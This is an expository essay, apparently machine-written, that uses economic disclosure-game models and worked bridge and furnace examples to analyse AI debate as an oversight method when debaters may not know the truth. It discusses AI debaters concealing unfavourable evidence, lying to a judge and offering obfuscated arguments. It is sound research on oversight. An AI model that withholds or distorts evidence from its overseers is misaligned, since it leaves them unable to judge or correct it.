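# Competing AI debaters who do not know the truth: the informed-advocate assumption

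## Disclosure games, AI debate and what it means to be informed

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for their human overseers. Two systems argue over an answer, and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner. Since about 1980, economists have studied a similar arrangement called disclosure games, in which parties with a stake in a decision choose which evidence to show the person making it. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that if the parties' interests are opposed enough, competition between them can reduce or even remove the decision-maker's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication. This is roughly what one would want from AI debate, but the parties in the economic models know the facts, and an AI debater may not.

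### A seller, a rival and a buyer

*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) introduces its subject with a household that needs a new furnace. The salesman shows a chart on which one model costs less over its lifetime than some competing models, and the household has to decide what to infer from it. We can extend the example by adding a rival who sells a different furnace and a laboratory report on how much fuel the first furnace burns. Both sellers have a copy of the report. Either can withhold it, but neither can forge one, because the buyer can check any report with the laboratory.

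The two sellers are senders, who have a stake in the decision and choose what information to pass on. The buyer is the receiver, who decides after hearing them. The state is the facts the right decision depends on, here the furnace's true fuel consumption. The report is hard evidence, which a sender can withhold but not fake.

*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) models hard evidence in its simplest form. A sender who has received a signal *s* can send either *s* or an empty message, φ. A sender who has received nothing can send only φ. Senders can therefore conceal evidence but cannot lie. A sender who has no signal looks exactly like one who is hiding a signal, and has no way to prove the difference.

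Other models give senders more choice over what to disclose. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a common rule that lets a sender disclose any subset of the evidence, so a seller with ten test runs can show only the best three. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) includes a case in which a sender who knows the state may disclose any range of possibilities that contains it. If a furnace burns 1,300 litres of oil a year, the seller may prove only that the figure lies between 800 and 1,400 litres, which is true but makes the furnace look more efficient than it is.

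Sellers also make unverifiable claims, which are statements that a sender can make whether or not they are true, such as "This is the most reliable furnace in its class." Economists call communication that consists only of costless, unverifiable claims cheap talk. Cheap talk always allows an outcome in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them, and Sanesi and Vaccari point out that adding a rival does not rule that outcome out. Most advertising probably falls between cheap talk and verifiable evidence. Sanesi and Vaccari's main model covers this middle ground by letting senders misreport at a cost that grows with the distance from the truth.

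What the buyer learns also depends on how she interprets silence. A sceptical buyer reasons that a seller with a good report would have shown it. Sellers with the best reports therefore disclose them, those with the next best disclose to avoid being mistaken for sellers with worse ones, and so on until only sellers with the worst reports have any reason to stay silent. Economists call this unravelling. *Naivety about hidden information* (Montero and Sheth, 2019) stresses that it works only if buyers treat undisclosed information with extreme scepticism. A naive buyer takes disclosed evidence at face value and infers nothing from silence.

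Real people are often closer to the naive buyer. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory games in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not seen, at least when they got no repeated feedback. *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition* (Penczynski, Koch and Zhang, 2025) found that competing sellers disclosed more, as theory predicts, but that buyers became more naive, which offset the gain. Describing the market as competitive was enough to change how buyers behaved. A guarantee that holds even for a naive receiver is therefore much more useful than one that needs a sceptic. AI debate would need the first kind, since its judge may know too little about the subject to notice what is missing.

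### The rules of AI debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method while working at OpenAI. Their concern was with tasks on which a human cannot tell a good answer from a bad one simply by looking at it. The simplest version of the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
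3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater wins.
5. The payoff is zero-sum: one debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as "reward the debater who said the most useful true thing." The debate is mainly a training method, and after training the system can state its answer without debating.

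Suppose a town official with no training in engineering has to judge whether a bridge design will fail. One debater says it will, because a particular cable will carry more than its rated load. The other replies that the load calculation counts the weight of the traffic twice. The first asks to see the line where the double counting occurs. The dispute is now about a single sum, which the official can check even though she could not have checked the design. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur cannot say which opening move is best but can count the score after two strong players have finished the game.

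The proposal's central claim is that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". It treats this as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting. If the claim is true, the hope is that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, when neither can do better by changing its strategy. But to refute a lie, the opponent has to recognise that the statement is false and convince the judge that it is.

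Debate differs from the furnace market in two ways. The seller wants to sell the furnace whatever the report contains, whereas a debater chooses which answer to defend and has no stake in an answer until it has stated one. Most of what debaters say also cannot be verified. A debater can offer hard evidence by showing the judge part of something too large to examine in full, such as a passage from a web page or a corner of an enormous photograph. Irving and colleagues insist that this material must be impossible to fake. They observe that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

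Their one experiment came close to a pure disclosure game. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit, and one had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge, an image classifier trained beforehand on small random samples of pixels, did not see the image. Each program named its digit at the start, and they then took turns revealing single pixels, which they could choose but not falsify. From six random pixels, the judge identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. When the liar could change its digit during the game, the honest side's win rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%.

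However, both programs saw the whole image and could try out moves with full access to the judge. The researchers deliberately used debaters who knew more than the judge as a stand-in for debaters who think better than the judge. The gain in accuracy therefore measures how much competition helps an ignorant judge when both debaters can already see the answer.

### The informed-advocate assumption

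The informed-advocate assumption is that the senders know the state, or at least that whoever would gain from revealing it does. In the stronger form, both sellers in the furnace market have read the laboratory's report. In the weaker form, only the seller needs to have it if the results are good, and only the rival if they are bad, because the other party would have kept quiet about it anyway.

Economic models usually assume the stronger form. In the single-sender game in *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022), the sender learns the state at the start. Sanesi and Vaccari's model has two senders with opposite biases, both of whom observe the state perfectly. According to Kartik and colleagues, most earlier work on disclosure by several senders gives the informed ones identical information. But in their own model, each sender may have no signal, and those who have one draw it separately.

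Another assumption that often goes unnoticed is that a sender who knows the state can also prove it. In the disclosure case of Sanesi and Vaccari, a sender who has observed the state can always disclose exactly that state, but nothing vaguer. The assumption is reasonable for a seller with a laboratory report, but much less so for an AI system whose grounds for an answer may be a very long calculation or something it cannot put into words.

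In the theory of AI debate the assumption enters through the mathematics. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Let *q* be the question, *x* a statement by the first debater and *y* the reply of the second. The first debater wins with best play if

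∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, if there is some statement *x* that the judge accepts whatever the reply *y*. Longer debates add further alternations of "there is" and "for all". If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, best play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The same judge without debaters could settle only what *H* can work out alone.

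The words "whatever the reply" describe an opponent who will find the damaging reply if one exists, which is a strong assumption. To secure it, Irving and colleagues allow the debaters unlimited computing power, and they call the result an analogy because no trainable system will come near it. Even with unlimited computing power, a debater could work out only what follows from the information it already has, so it could not work out how the coin landed.

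The same authors did consider debaters who do not know the truth. They want the judge to reward a debater for admitting ignorance, provided that it can successfully argue that the ignorance is justified. Without this condition, a debater could plead ignorance on every question and the debate would be useless. The seller with no report has no such option, because the seller cannot prove that the drawer is empty. Whether the remedy works can be only partly checked. An observer would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time, but might not notice a confident answer from a debater that should have admitted ignorance, if the opponent could not win by pointing this out.

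AI systems raise one more difficulty, latent knowledge, which is information that a model holds or uses internally but does not report. For instance, a model might rely on an estimate of a bridge's strength but leave that estimate out of its answer.

### Five conditions a debater can be in

Whether a debater is informed depends on the question as well as the debater. The same model may know a lot about cables and nothing about the soil under a pier. Suppose the bridge design will fail because its steel turns brittle in the cold of the valley where the town plans to build it. A debater asked "Will this bridge design fail?" can then be in any of five conditions.

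1. It knows that the design will fail and can prove it. It has a laboratory's fracture test and the valley's temperature records, and puts both before the judge.

2. It may lack the evidence, whatever its opponent has. This is independent ignorance: each debater may or may not have obtained the fracture test, and a judge who hears nothing about brittle steel cannot tell whether a debater is uninformed or is holding the test back.

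3. It lacks the same fact as its opponent, a case of shared ignorance. If nobody has tested the steel in the cold, neither debater can raise the matter; and two copies of one model, which Irving and colleagues suggest using so as to match the debaters in strength, are likely to have many of the same gaps.

4. It holds only one part of the answer. With divided knowledge, one debater knows the temperature at which the steel turns brittle and the other knows how cold the valley gets, and neither fact alone shows that the bridge will fail.

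5. It knows the answer but cannot show or say why. It may be sure that a long calculation in favour of the design is wrong and yet be unable to find the faulty step, in which case the calculation is an obfuscated argument, or its knowledge of the weakness may be latent, and drawing that out when the overseer cannot check the report is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

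## Why opposed senders reveal the truth when they know it

A debater that can prove a bridge design will fail does not have to show the judge the proof. Economic theory gives two reasons to expect the proof to be revealed anyway. A judge who is suspicious of silence can prompt disclosure even from a single debater, and competition between opposed debaters can lead to disclosure even if the judge is naive.

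### One sender and a sceptical receiver

Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, sets out the standard single-sender model. The sender knows a number *t*, and the receiver chooses an estimate *a*. The sender's payoff is *a*, so it wants the estimate as high as possible. The receiver's payoff is −(*a* − *t*)², so she wants it to be accurate. The sender can prove any true fact about *t*, an assumption called complete provability, but may prove less or nothing.

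Suppose a furnace's efficiency is 60, 70, 80 or 90%, with equal probability, and a household will pay more the higher its estimate. If every seller stayed silent, the household would estimate 75%, and the seller of a 90% furnace would do better by proving the figure. Once the household expects this, silence implies 60, 70 or 80%. The estimate after silence falls to 70%, so the seller of an 80% furnace discloses too. Silence now implies 60 or 70%, the estimate falls to 65%, and the seller of a 70% furnace also discloses. Only the seller of a 60% furnace gains nothing by disclosing, so the household infers 60% from silence. This unravelling is complete in every equilibrium of the model, so the household always learns the truth.

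Vague evidence does not help the seller either, because a sceptical receiver interprets evidence in the way least favourable to the sender. If a seller proves only that a furnace burns between 800 and 1,400 litres of oil a year, a sceptical buyer assumes 1,400. A seller whose furnace burns 1,300 litres therefore does best to prove that exact figure.

To reason like this, the receiver must know what the seller wants her to believe and could have shown her. A household that has never heard of flue corrosion, for example, will not notice that the brochure leaves it out. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* found that competition may be unnecessary if the receiver is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the sender's preferences.

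Even a sophisticated receiver can end up with a bad outcome when her decision is yes-or-no. Suppose the price is fixed and the furnace is worth buying only if its efficiency is above 72%. The average efficiency is 75%, so a household that hears nothing will buy. The seller of the 90% furnace makes the sale without proving anything and has no reason to start the unravelling. Lipman shows that such a game has one equilibrium in which the sender proves everything and another in which the sender proves nothing and the receiver always accepts. In the second, the household also buys furnaces it should turn down. A rival who would gain from a refusal and had the laboratory report on a 60% furnace could prevent that sale by showing the report.

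### Two opposed senders and a naive receiver

With opposed senders, the receiver can be naive. The guarantee then rests on four premises:

1. The senders know the state.
2. Evidence is hard, and a sender who knows the state can prove exactly what it is.
3. Interests are sufficiently opposed. Whenever the receiver is about to decide wrongly, at least one sender would prefer the decision she would make with full information.
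4. Every sender can speak, so nobody can keep a sender's evidence from the receiver.

If all four hold, the receiver makes the fully informed decision in every state, in any equilibrium where the senders do not randomize their disclosures. The proof is by contradiction. Let *s* be the true state and *d\** the right decision in *s*.

1. Suppose there is an equilibrium in which the senders' disclosures in state *s* lead the receiver to some other decision, *d*.
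2. Because interests are sufficiently opposed, some sender, A, prefers *d\** to *d*.
3. A knows that the state is *s*. The proof uses a sender's knowledge at this line and nowhere else.
4. Because evidence is hard and A can speak, A can prove to the receiver that the state is *s*.
5. Everything the other senders have disclosed is true, so none of it conflicts with A's proof. The receiver takes the proof at face value and chooses *d\**.
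6. A is better off than before. A would therefore not have kept to its original disclosure, and what we supposed to be an equilibrium is not one.

Such an equilibrium exists. If at least two senders know the state and all of them prove it, no sender can change the decision by staying silent.

In this argument, the receiver does not need to know what the senders want or what they could have shown her. The senders do not all need to know the state either, as long as whoever would gain from correcting a mistake knows it. That condition is the weaker form of the informed-advocate assumption. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) summarize the 1986 result similarly in *Competition in Persuasion*, writing that full revelation is the only equilibrium if, in each state, some sender wants that state to be known.

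Two senders who rank all the decisions in opposite orders always satisfy the premise about interests, because any mistake that benefits one hurts the other. The zero-sum payoff in AI debate has the same effect if one debater is defending the right answer. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* gives a second favourable case, in which the receiver wants to advance the senders' welfare. If the right decision is the one that maximises the sum of their payoffs, any other decision leaves at least one sender worse off, and that sender has a reason to speak.

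Several senders may still hide the truth if they share an interest in hiding it. Two furnace sellers may both profit if a household replaces a furnace that has ten good years left, in which case neither has a reason to mention its condition. The same work found that in such settings, competition is enough to reveal the truth only when the receiver is sophisticated and sceptical.

### A bridge that is sound, worn or unsafe

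A town council has to decide what to do about an old bridge. The bridge is sound, worn or unsafe, and the council considers these equally likely. A contractor wants as much building work as possible, and a taxpayers' association wants to spend as little as possible. Both have an engineer's survey that establishes the condition of the bridge. Each can show the council the whole survey, some of its pages or nothing. The payoffs are as follows.

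| | Leave it | Repair it | Replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council, if the bridge is sound | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Council, if the bridge is worn | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| Council, if the bridge is unsafe | −6 | −2 | 0 |
| Contractor, whatever the state | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Association, whatever the state | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A naive council repairs the bridge if nobody shows it anything, because repair has the highest average payoff (−1, compared with about −1.7 for replacement and −2.7 for doing nothing).

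If the bridge is sound, the association shows the survey and gets 2 instead of 1. If it is unsafe, the contractor shows the survey for the same gain. If it is worn, silence would lead to the right decision, but the contractor can try to do better by showing only the pages that rule out a sound bridge. The council would then think the bridge equally likely to be worn or unsafe, and would replace it. The association prevents this by producing the rest of the survey, which gives it 1 instead of 0. The council therefore decides correctly in all three states without having to infer anything from silence.

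Now suppose the bridge is sound but the association's copy of the survey has been lost in the post. Such a loss is equally likely whatever the survey found. The contractor knows the bridge is sound and says nothing. No true evidence would persuade the council to replace a sound bridge, so a repair is the best the contractor can hope for. The council repairs a bridge that needed no work and gets −1 instead of 0. The proof fails at its third line because the association would have gained from revealing the truth but did not know it.

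If the contractor's copy had gone missing instead, the council would still have left the sound bridge alone, because only the association had a reason to reveal its condition. When a bridge is unsafe, only the contractor has a reason to reveal that. The association can then lose its copy without doing any harm, but if the contractor loses its copy, the council merely repairs a bridge that it should replace. An uninformed sender is therefore dangerous only in the states where that sender had a reason to speak, and nobody can tell in advance which states those are without knowing something about the answer.

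### How much the senders have to prove

The bridge example has three possible decisions, and Sanesi and Vaccari prove a stronger result for cases with two. The state is a number θ, and the receiver wants to choose action *a*⁺ if θ is positive and *a*⁻ if it is negative. One sender favours *a*⁺ even in some negative states, down to a threshold τ₁, and the other favours *a*⁻ even in some positive states, up to a threshold τ₂. In every equilibrium of the game with hard evidence, the receiver chooses correctly except perhaps at θ = 0, where she is indifferent.

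The same reasoning also covers senders who randomise. If θ is positive and there is any chance of *a*⁻, the first sender can remove that chance by proving θ. The second sender can likewise rule out *a*⁺ when θ is negative. With only the first sender, the receiver can go wrong when θ lies between τ₁ and 0, where the sender wants *a*⁺ but she should choose *a*⁻. Adding the rival therefore never makes her decisions worse in this game, although it can lower total welfare if the senders together would have gained more from her mistake than she would have lost.

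None of this holds for cheap talk. The receiver may listen to one sender and ignore the other. The ignored sender then has no reason to say anything informative, so it is reasonable to ignore him. There is also a more informative equilibrium, in which each sender recommends the action he prefers. The receiver learns something when the two agree, but when they disagree she knows only that θ lies between τ₁ and τ₂. A more biased rival widens that range. Two debaters rewarded only for winning would always disagree, so their bare recommendations would carry no information.

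In Sanesi and Vaccari's main model, where a sender loses more the further its report is from the truth, the result lies in between. Both senders report truthfully when θ is far enough from zero, but near zero they sometimes misreport, and some mistakes remain. Under the paper's criterion for choosing among equilibria, adding a rival helps the receiver if the rival loses enough by misreporting. A receiver who is sceptical enough can learn almost everything from a single sender, and may then be better off without competition.

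Opposed senders can also reveal the truth with much less evidence than a complete survey. Lipman describes a lawsuit in which one lawyer wants the judge to award high damages and the other wants low damages. The first lawyer has no evidence. The second can prove only that the damages are not *d*, for one value of *d*, and only if that is true. The first lawyer names a figure. The second presents his evidence and names another figure. The judge accepts the first figure unless the second lawyer has refuted it, in which case she accepts the second.

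Under this rule the first lawyer tells the truth. If the true damages are $40,000 and she claims $60,000, her opponent can prove that figure wrong and then name a very low one. If she claims $40,000, he cannot refute her. The judge reaches the right figure without knowing what the lawyers want or what amounts are possible. Lipman adds that this works only because the lawyers speak in turn.

This is closer to AI debate than the furnace market is, because one side makes an unverifiable claim and the other tries to refute it. But ignorance does more harm here. If the first lawyer makes a small, honest error and claims that the damages are $45,000, her opponent can refute that figure and claim that they are zero, and the judge will believe him. When senders can prove the state outright, one sender's ignorance does no harm as long as the other has a reason to reveal the facts.

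### Tests chosen before anyone knows the result

A second family of models drops the assumption that senders know the state. Each sender chooses an experiment, and the receiver sees both its design and its result. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion because the receiver updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and the sender influences them by choosing what she will learn. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2022) studies senders who choose their experiments at the same time and have exactly opposed interests in the receiver's final belief. Given the state, the experiments are independent, like two separately commissioned reports.

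Suppose that nobody has surveyed the bridge. It has a 30% chance of being unsafe, and the council will replace it if that probability reaches 60%. A contractor acting alone would choose a test that flags every unsafe bridge and also two in seven sound ones, rather than an accurate test. This test flags half of all bridges, and a flagged bridge has exactly a 60% chance of being unsafe. The council therefore replaces the bridge half the time, although it is unsafe only 30% of the time.

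The association can stop this by commissioning a test that settles the matter, which brings the figure back to 30%. The contractor could do the same if it were losing out. Each side can force full revelation, and one side's gain is the other's loss, so neither can do better in equilibrium than it would under full revelation.

We still have to show that the council must learn the truth. Suppose the association's test sometimes leaves the council in doubt, and the lowest probability that the bridge is unsafe in those cases is 10%. The contractor can respond with a test that either proves the bridge is sound or gives a second result which, taken alone, would raise the probability that it is unsafe to 86%. Combined with the association's 10%, the second result gives about 61%, so the council replaces the bridge. The council now replaces every unsafe bridge and some sound ones, so the contractor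 does better than under full revelation. We have just seen that this cannot happen in equilibrium, so the association's test cannot leave any doubt.

Ravindran and Cui generalise this argument to any finite number of states and senders. If a single receiver chooses from a finite set of actions, and there are no exact ties, every equilibrium gives her enough information to take the best action. She learns the state in every equilibrium if and only if a different action is best in each state. In their main illustration, an oil lobbyist and an environmental lobbyist try to influence a politician who can pass no climate law, a weak one or a strong one. Apart from scale, the lobbyists have the same payoffs as the association and the contractor. If the politician would choose a different option for each level of threat (low, medium or high), she always learns the level. If she would choose the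 strong law for both a medium and a high threat, the lobbyists may leave her unsure which of the two she faces, but she still passes the right law.

The lobbyists do not need to know anything about the climate when they commission their reports. Gentzkow and Kamenica likewise assume that senders have no private information when they choose what to reveal. But a test of the state must be available. In AI debate, a debater that does not know whether a program will crash on a certain input could still ask the judge to watch the program run. The theory therefore offers some hope for cases where the debaters do not know a fact but somebody can check it.

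The tests have to be good enough, and each sender needs access to them. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two drug companies can each reveal how well their own drug works but not how well their rival's does. Half of the customers buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if they think a drug is more likely than not to be highly effective. If neither company reveals anything, each sells to 25% of customers. If both reveal how well their drugs work, each sells to 34%. But if only one does, it sells to 20% and its rival sells to 40%, so each company does better by revealing nothing, whatever the other does. Competition therefore leaves customers with no information, although the companies would have revealed everything if they had colluded. If each company could test the other's drug, full revelation would be an equilibrium.

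The companies' interests are not exactly opposed, since both gain when both reveal. Even with exactly opposed senders, Ravindran and Cui find that competition can reduce information if the available experiments are very limited. A version of their full-revelation result still holds if each sender has only one imperfect test but can repeat it as often as it likes, subject to a mild technical condition.

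These models also assume that a sender cannot hide an unfavorable result. A debater that can run the program privately and then decide whether to mention it is back in a disclosure game. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) combine the two stages in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*. In their model, senders choose their tests publicly, see the results privately and then decide what verifiable evidence to pass on. More competition still tends to increase the information revealed. But the receiver in this model knows which tests the senders chose, and therefore what a silent sender could have shown her, while the judge of an AI debate may not know whether a debater has run a test at all.

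## Senders who may have no evidence

When a judge hears nothing about a test, the debater may never have run it, or may have run it and disliked the result. Economists usually model this doubt with an assumption from *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985), which studied why managers are reluctant to release information such as earnings forecasts. The sender has evidence with probability *p*, and a sender without evidence cannot prove that they have none. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes this as a second layer of uncertainty. The receiver is unsure about the facts and also about whether the sender knows them, so unravelling fails.

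### How much a single sender hides

Suppose a contractor gains more the higher a town council's estimate of the probability that a bridge is unsafe. The council's initial estimate is 50%. The contractor has a test result with probability *p*. The result justifies some probability *s* that the bridge is unsafe, and every value of *s* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the contractor shows the result, the council adopts *s* as its estimate. The contractor will therefore show every result with *s* above some threshold *ŝ* and hide the rest.

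Kartik and colleagues give the council's estimate after silence, η, as

η = [(1 − *p*) π + *p* *F*(*ŝ*) *E*(*s* | *s* < *ŝ*)] / [1 − *p* + *p* *F*(*ŝ*)].

Here π is the council's initial estimate, *F*(*ŝ*) is the probability that a result falls below the threshold, and *E*(*s* | *s* < *ŝ*) is the average of the results that do. The council should stay at π if the contractor has no result and move to the average hidden result if the contractor is hiding one. The formula averages these two estimates, weighted by how likely each explanation for the silence is.

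A contractor whose result lies exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between showing it and hiding it, so η = *ŝ*. In the bridge example π = 1/2, *F*(*ŝ*) = *ŝ*, and the average hidden result is *ŝ*/2. Substituting these gives

(1 − *p*)/2 + *pŝ*²/2 = *ŝ*(1 − *p* + *pŝ*),

which rearranges to *ŝ*² = (1 − *p*)(1 − *ŝ*)². Taking square roots and solving for *ŝ* gives

*ŝ* = √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)).

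At *p* = 0.5 the threshold is 0.41, and at *p* = 0.9 it is 0.24. As *p* approaches 1, the threshold falls to zero, which restores complete unravelling.

When *p* = 0.5, the unravelling starts but soon stops. If the council stayed at 50% after silence, the contractor would hide every result below 0.5. A council that expected this would lower its estimate after silence to 41.7%, so the contractor would start showing results between 0.417 and 0.5. The next round lowers the estimate only to 41.4%, and it stops there because the contractor may really have no result. Kartik and colleagues show that the equilibrium threshold is also the one that gives the lowest estimate after silence.

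A naive council stays at 50% after silence, so the contractor hides every result below 0.5. The following table shows how often the contractor has a result and hides it from each kind of council.

| Chance that the contractor has a result | Threshold with a sceptical council | Has a result and hides it, sceptical council | Has a result and hides it, naive council |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 20.7% | 25.0% |
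| 75% | 0.33 | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 21.6% | 45.0% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 9.0% | 49.5% |

Scepticism helps a great deal when the sender almost always knows, but little when the sender is often uninformed. Even with a sceptical council, a contractor that has a result 90% of the time hides one about as often as a contractor that has a result half the time, because it shows a larger share of its results but also has more of them.

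### Other senders and the cost of speaking

When there is a second sender with its own test, Kartik and colleagues assume that the two results are independent given the true state of the bridge. If sending a message costs nothing, each sender keeps the threshold it would have used alone, whether the two have the same bias or opposite ones. With *p* = 0.5, the contractor still hides results below 0.41, and a taxpayers' association that wants the council to think the bridge is sound hides results above 0.59. The council is better off because it hears from two sources, but neither source discloses more than it would alone.

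The reason lies in how a sender expects other people's evidence to affect the receiver. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, proved that when two people start from different beliefs, each expects better information to bring the other's belief closer to his own, on average. Suppose the contractor thinks there is a 70% chance that the bridge is unsafe and the council thinks there is a 40% chance. An inspector then runs a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. The council's estimate will rise to 73% if the test indicates danger and fall to 14% if it indicates safety. The contractor thinks the test has a 62% chance of indicating danger, and so expects the council's estimate to average about 51%. The council gives that result only a 44% chance, and so expects its estimate to average 40%, where it started.

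At the threshold without message costs, the contractor's belief is the same as the council's belief after silence, so the contractor expects the other sender's evidence to make no difference on average and has no reason to change its behaviour.

This agreement can fail when disclosure is costly, as it might be if preparing evidence requires lawyers or reveals a trade secret to competitors. A contractor that has to pay to show a result will do so only if the result would make the council think the bridge is clearly more dangerous than it would believe after silence. At the new threshold, the contractor therefore thinks the bridge is more dangerous than the council does after hearing nothing. It expects the other sender's evidence to move the council partway toward its own view without its having to pay, so it has less reason to disclose. When disclosure is costly, each sender thus discloses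 less if there are more senders.

Senders can instead be penalised for concealing evidence. Kartik and colleagues mention the $70 million fine that American regulators imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. A sender that risks a fine will disclose even some results that look worse than silence. At the point where it is indifferent between disclosing and concealing, it holds a less favourable belief than the council would after silence, and it expects other evidence to pull the council down towards that belief. This makes silence less attractive, so each sender discloses more when others do. Someone training AI debaters could try checking what each debater had found and penalising omissions. If the model carries over, adding debaters would then make each of them disclose more.

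If disclosing evidence lowers a sender's payoff, an extra sender can leave the receiver worse off, even if the senders are opposed. Kartik and colleagues give an example in which the prior is again 50% and each sender has a test result with probability 0.8. A result is conclusive 30% of the time and otherwise justifies a belief of 0.3 or 0.7. Showing a result lowers the sender's payoff by 0.36, on a scale where moving the receiver's belief from 0 to 1 is worth 1.

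A contractor acting alone shows results of 0.7 and 1. It shows a result of 0.7 because doing so is worth 0.34 after the cost, while silence would leave the council's estimate at 0.307. With an opposed sender present, the contractor expects silence to leave the estimate at 0.341 or higher, so it no longer shows a result of 0.7. The association reasons in the same way, so both senders now show only conclusive results, and the council's average squared error rises from 0.1864 to 0.19.

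This is a very small loss, in an example built to show that a loss is possible. Oddly, if the cost rises to 0.38, there is an equilibrium in which one sender gives up entirely and the other goes back to showing both of its favourable results, which returns the council's error to 0.1864.

AI debaters speak in turn, whereas these senders speak at the same time. Kartik and colleagues find that when two senders speak in turn and there are no message costs, the first still uses the threshold it would have used alone. The second sender's threshold depends on what the first said.

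### When both senders may hold the same report

The result that thresholds do not change depends on each sender having a separate test. Suppose instead that there is only one test and each sender independently has a copy of the report with probability *p*. Kartik and colleagues prove that opposed senders then each disclose strictly less than they would alone, even without message costs. When both are silent, the association may be hiding a result that shows danger, or the contractor may be hiding one that shows safety. Silence therefore hurts the contractor's case less than it would if the contractor were the only sender.

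In the bridge example, the two suspicions cancel exactly, so the council's estimate stays at 50% when neither side shows a result. The contractor shows only results above 0.5, and the association shows only results below 0.5. The most sceptical council ends up with the same estimate as a naive one. The council is still better off than with the contractor alone, because every result now reaches it with probability *p*, including the lowest ones, which a lone contractor would never show.

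When the two senders are unevenly informed, adding the second has mixed effects on what the council sees. If the contractor has the report with probability 0.9 and the association with probability 0.5, the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.31 between them. A contractor acting alone would show every result it had above 0.24. With both senders, the council sees results between 0.24 and 0.31 only half the time, down from 90%. But it also sees half of the results below 0.24, which the contractor alone would always hide.

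### Evidence that one side has and does not need

We can now calculate what opposition achieves with a naive council when the senders may lack the evidence, using only the probabilities of who has it. A single report settles whether the bridge is safe and favours one of the two senders. Each sender has a copy with probability *p*, independently of the other. The favoured sender shows the report if it has a copy, and the other sender keeps quiet.

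| Who has the report | Probability | At *p* = 0.5 | At *p* = 0.9 | What the council sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both senders | *p*² | 25% | 81% | The report |
| Only the sender it favours | *p*(1 − *p*) | 25% | 9% | The report |
| Only the sender it hurts | *p*(1 − *p*) | 25% | 9% | Nothing |
| Neither sender | (1 − *p*)² | 25% | 1% | Nothing |

The report reaches the council with probability *p*, the sum of the first two rows. The sender it hurts adds nothing to this probability. In the third row, only that sender has the report, so the council never sees it despite the competition. This happens with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest, at 25%, when each sender has an even chance of being informed.

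Under shared ignorance, either both senders have the report or neither does. The report again reaches the council with probability *p*, but now the third row is empty, because whenever anybody has the report, the sender it favours has it too and shows it to the council. The council therefore misses the report only when nobody has it, whereas under independent ignorance it sometimes misses the report because a sender is hiding it.

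The choice of remedy depends on whether the senders' ignorance is independent or shared. If it is independent, a rule forcing both senders to hand over everything they had would produce the report with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)², which is 75% instead of 50% at *p* = 0.5. Putting two independently informed senders on each side would have the same effect. Neither measure would help if the ignorance were shared, because the original senders would have nothing more to hand over and the extra senders would also lack the report.

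Most real cases probably fall between independent and shared ignorance. *On the Optimality of Diverse Expert Panels in Persuasion Games* (Bhattacharya, Goltsman and Mukherjee, 2017) describes two ways experts can become informed or uninformed together. They may consult some of the same sources, or they may run separate tests on the same data, which may be too poor for either test to work. If ρ measures how much the two experts tend to be informed together, the probability that only the sender hurt by the report has it falls to *p*(1 − *p*) − ρ. Two AI debaters that search for documents separately would be closer to independent ignorance, while two copies of one model reading the same documents would be closer to shared ignorance.

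AI debate may also avoid some of this loss by letting debaters choose their answers. A debater that finds the report before stating an answer can adopt the answer the report supports. If both debaters do this, the report comes out whenever either has it. But the loss returns if the debaters are assigned sides or find the report only after committing to an answer.

### Whether the senders should be opposed at all

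Bhattacharya and colleagues found that when experts may be uninformed, a council often should not want them on opposite sides. In their model, the state and the decision are both numbers between 0 and 1, and each expert wants the decision to be as close as possible to one end. An informed expert knows the state exactly and may report it or pretend to be uninformed.

With opposed experts, exactly one expert would report any given state, so the receiver learns it with the probability that a single expert is informed. With two experts on the same side, both would report some states and neither would report others. The receiver compensates by treating silence with more suspicion, which makes the experts willing to report more states. Bhattacharya and colleagues prove that if the experts' chances of being informed are independent, a panel with one shared bias is best under fairly standard conditions,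 which hold, for example, when states are uniformly distributed and the loss is the squared error. Once the correlation between the experts' chances is high enough, the opposed panel is best.

In the uniform case, suppose each expert has a 50% chance of being informed. The entries below are the receiver's average squared error, which would be 0.083 with no experts.

| | Opposed experts | Experts on the same side |
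|---|---|---|
| Sceptical receiver, independent ignorance | 0.042 | 0.037 |
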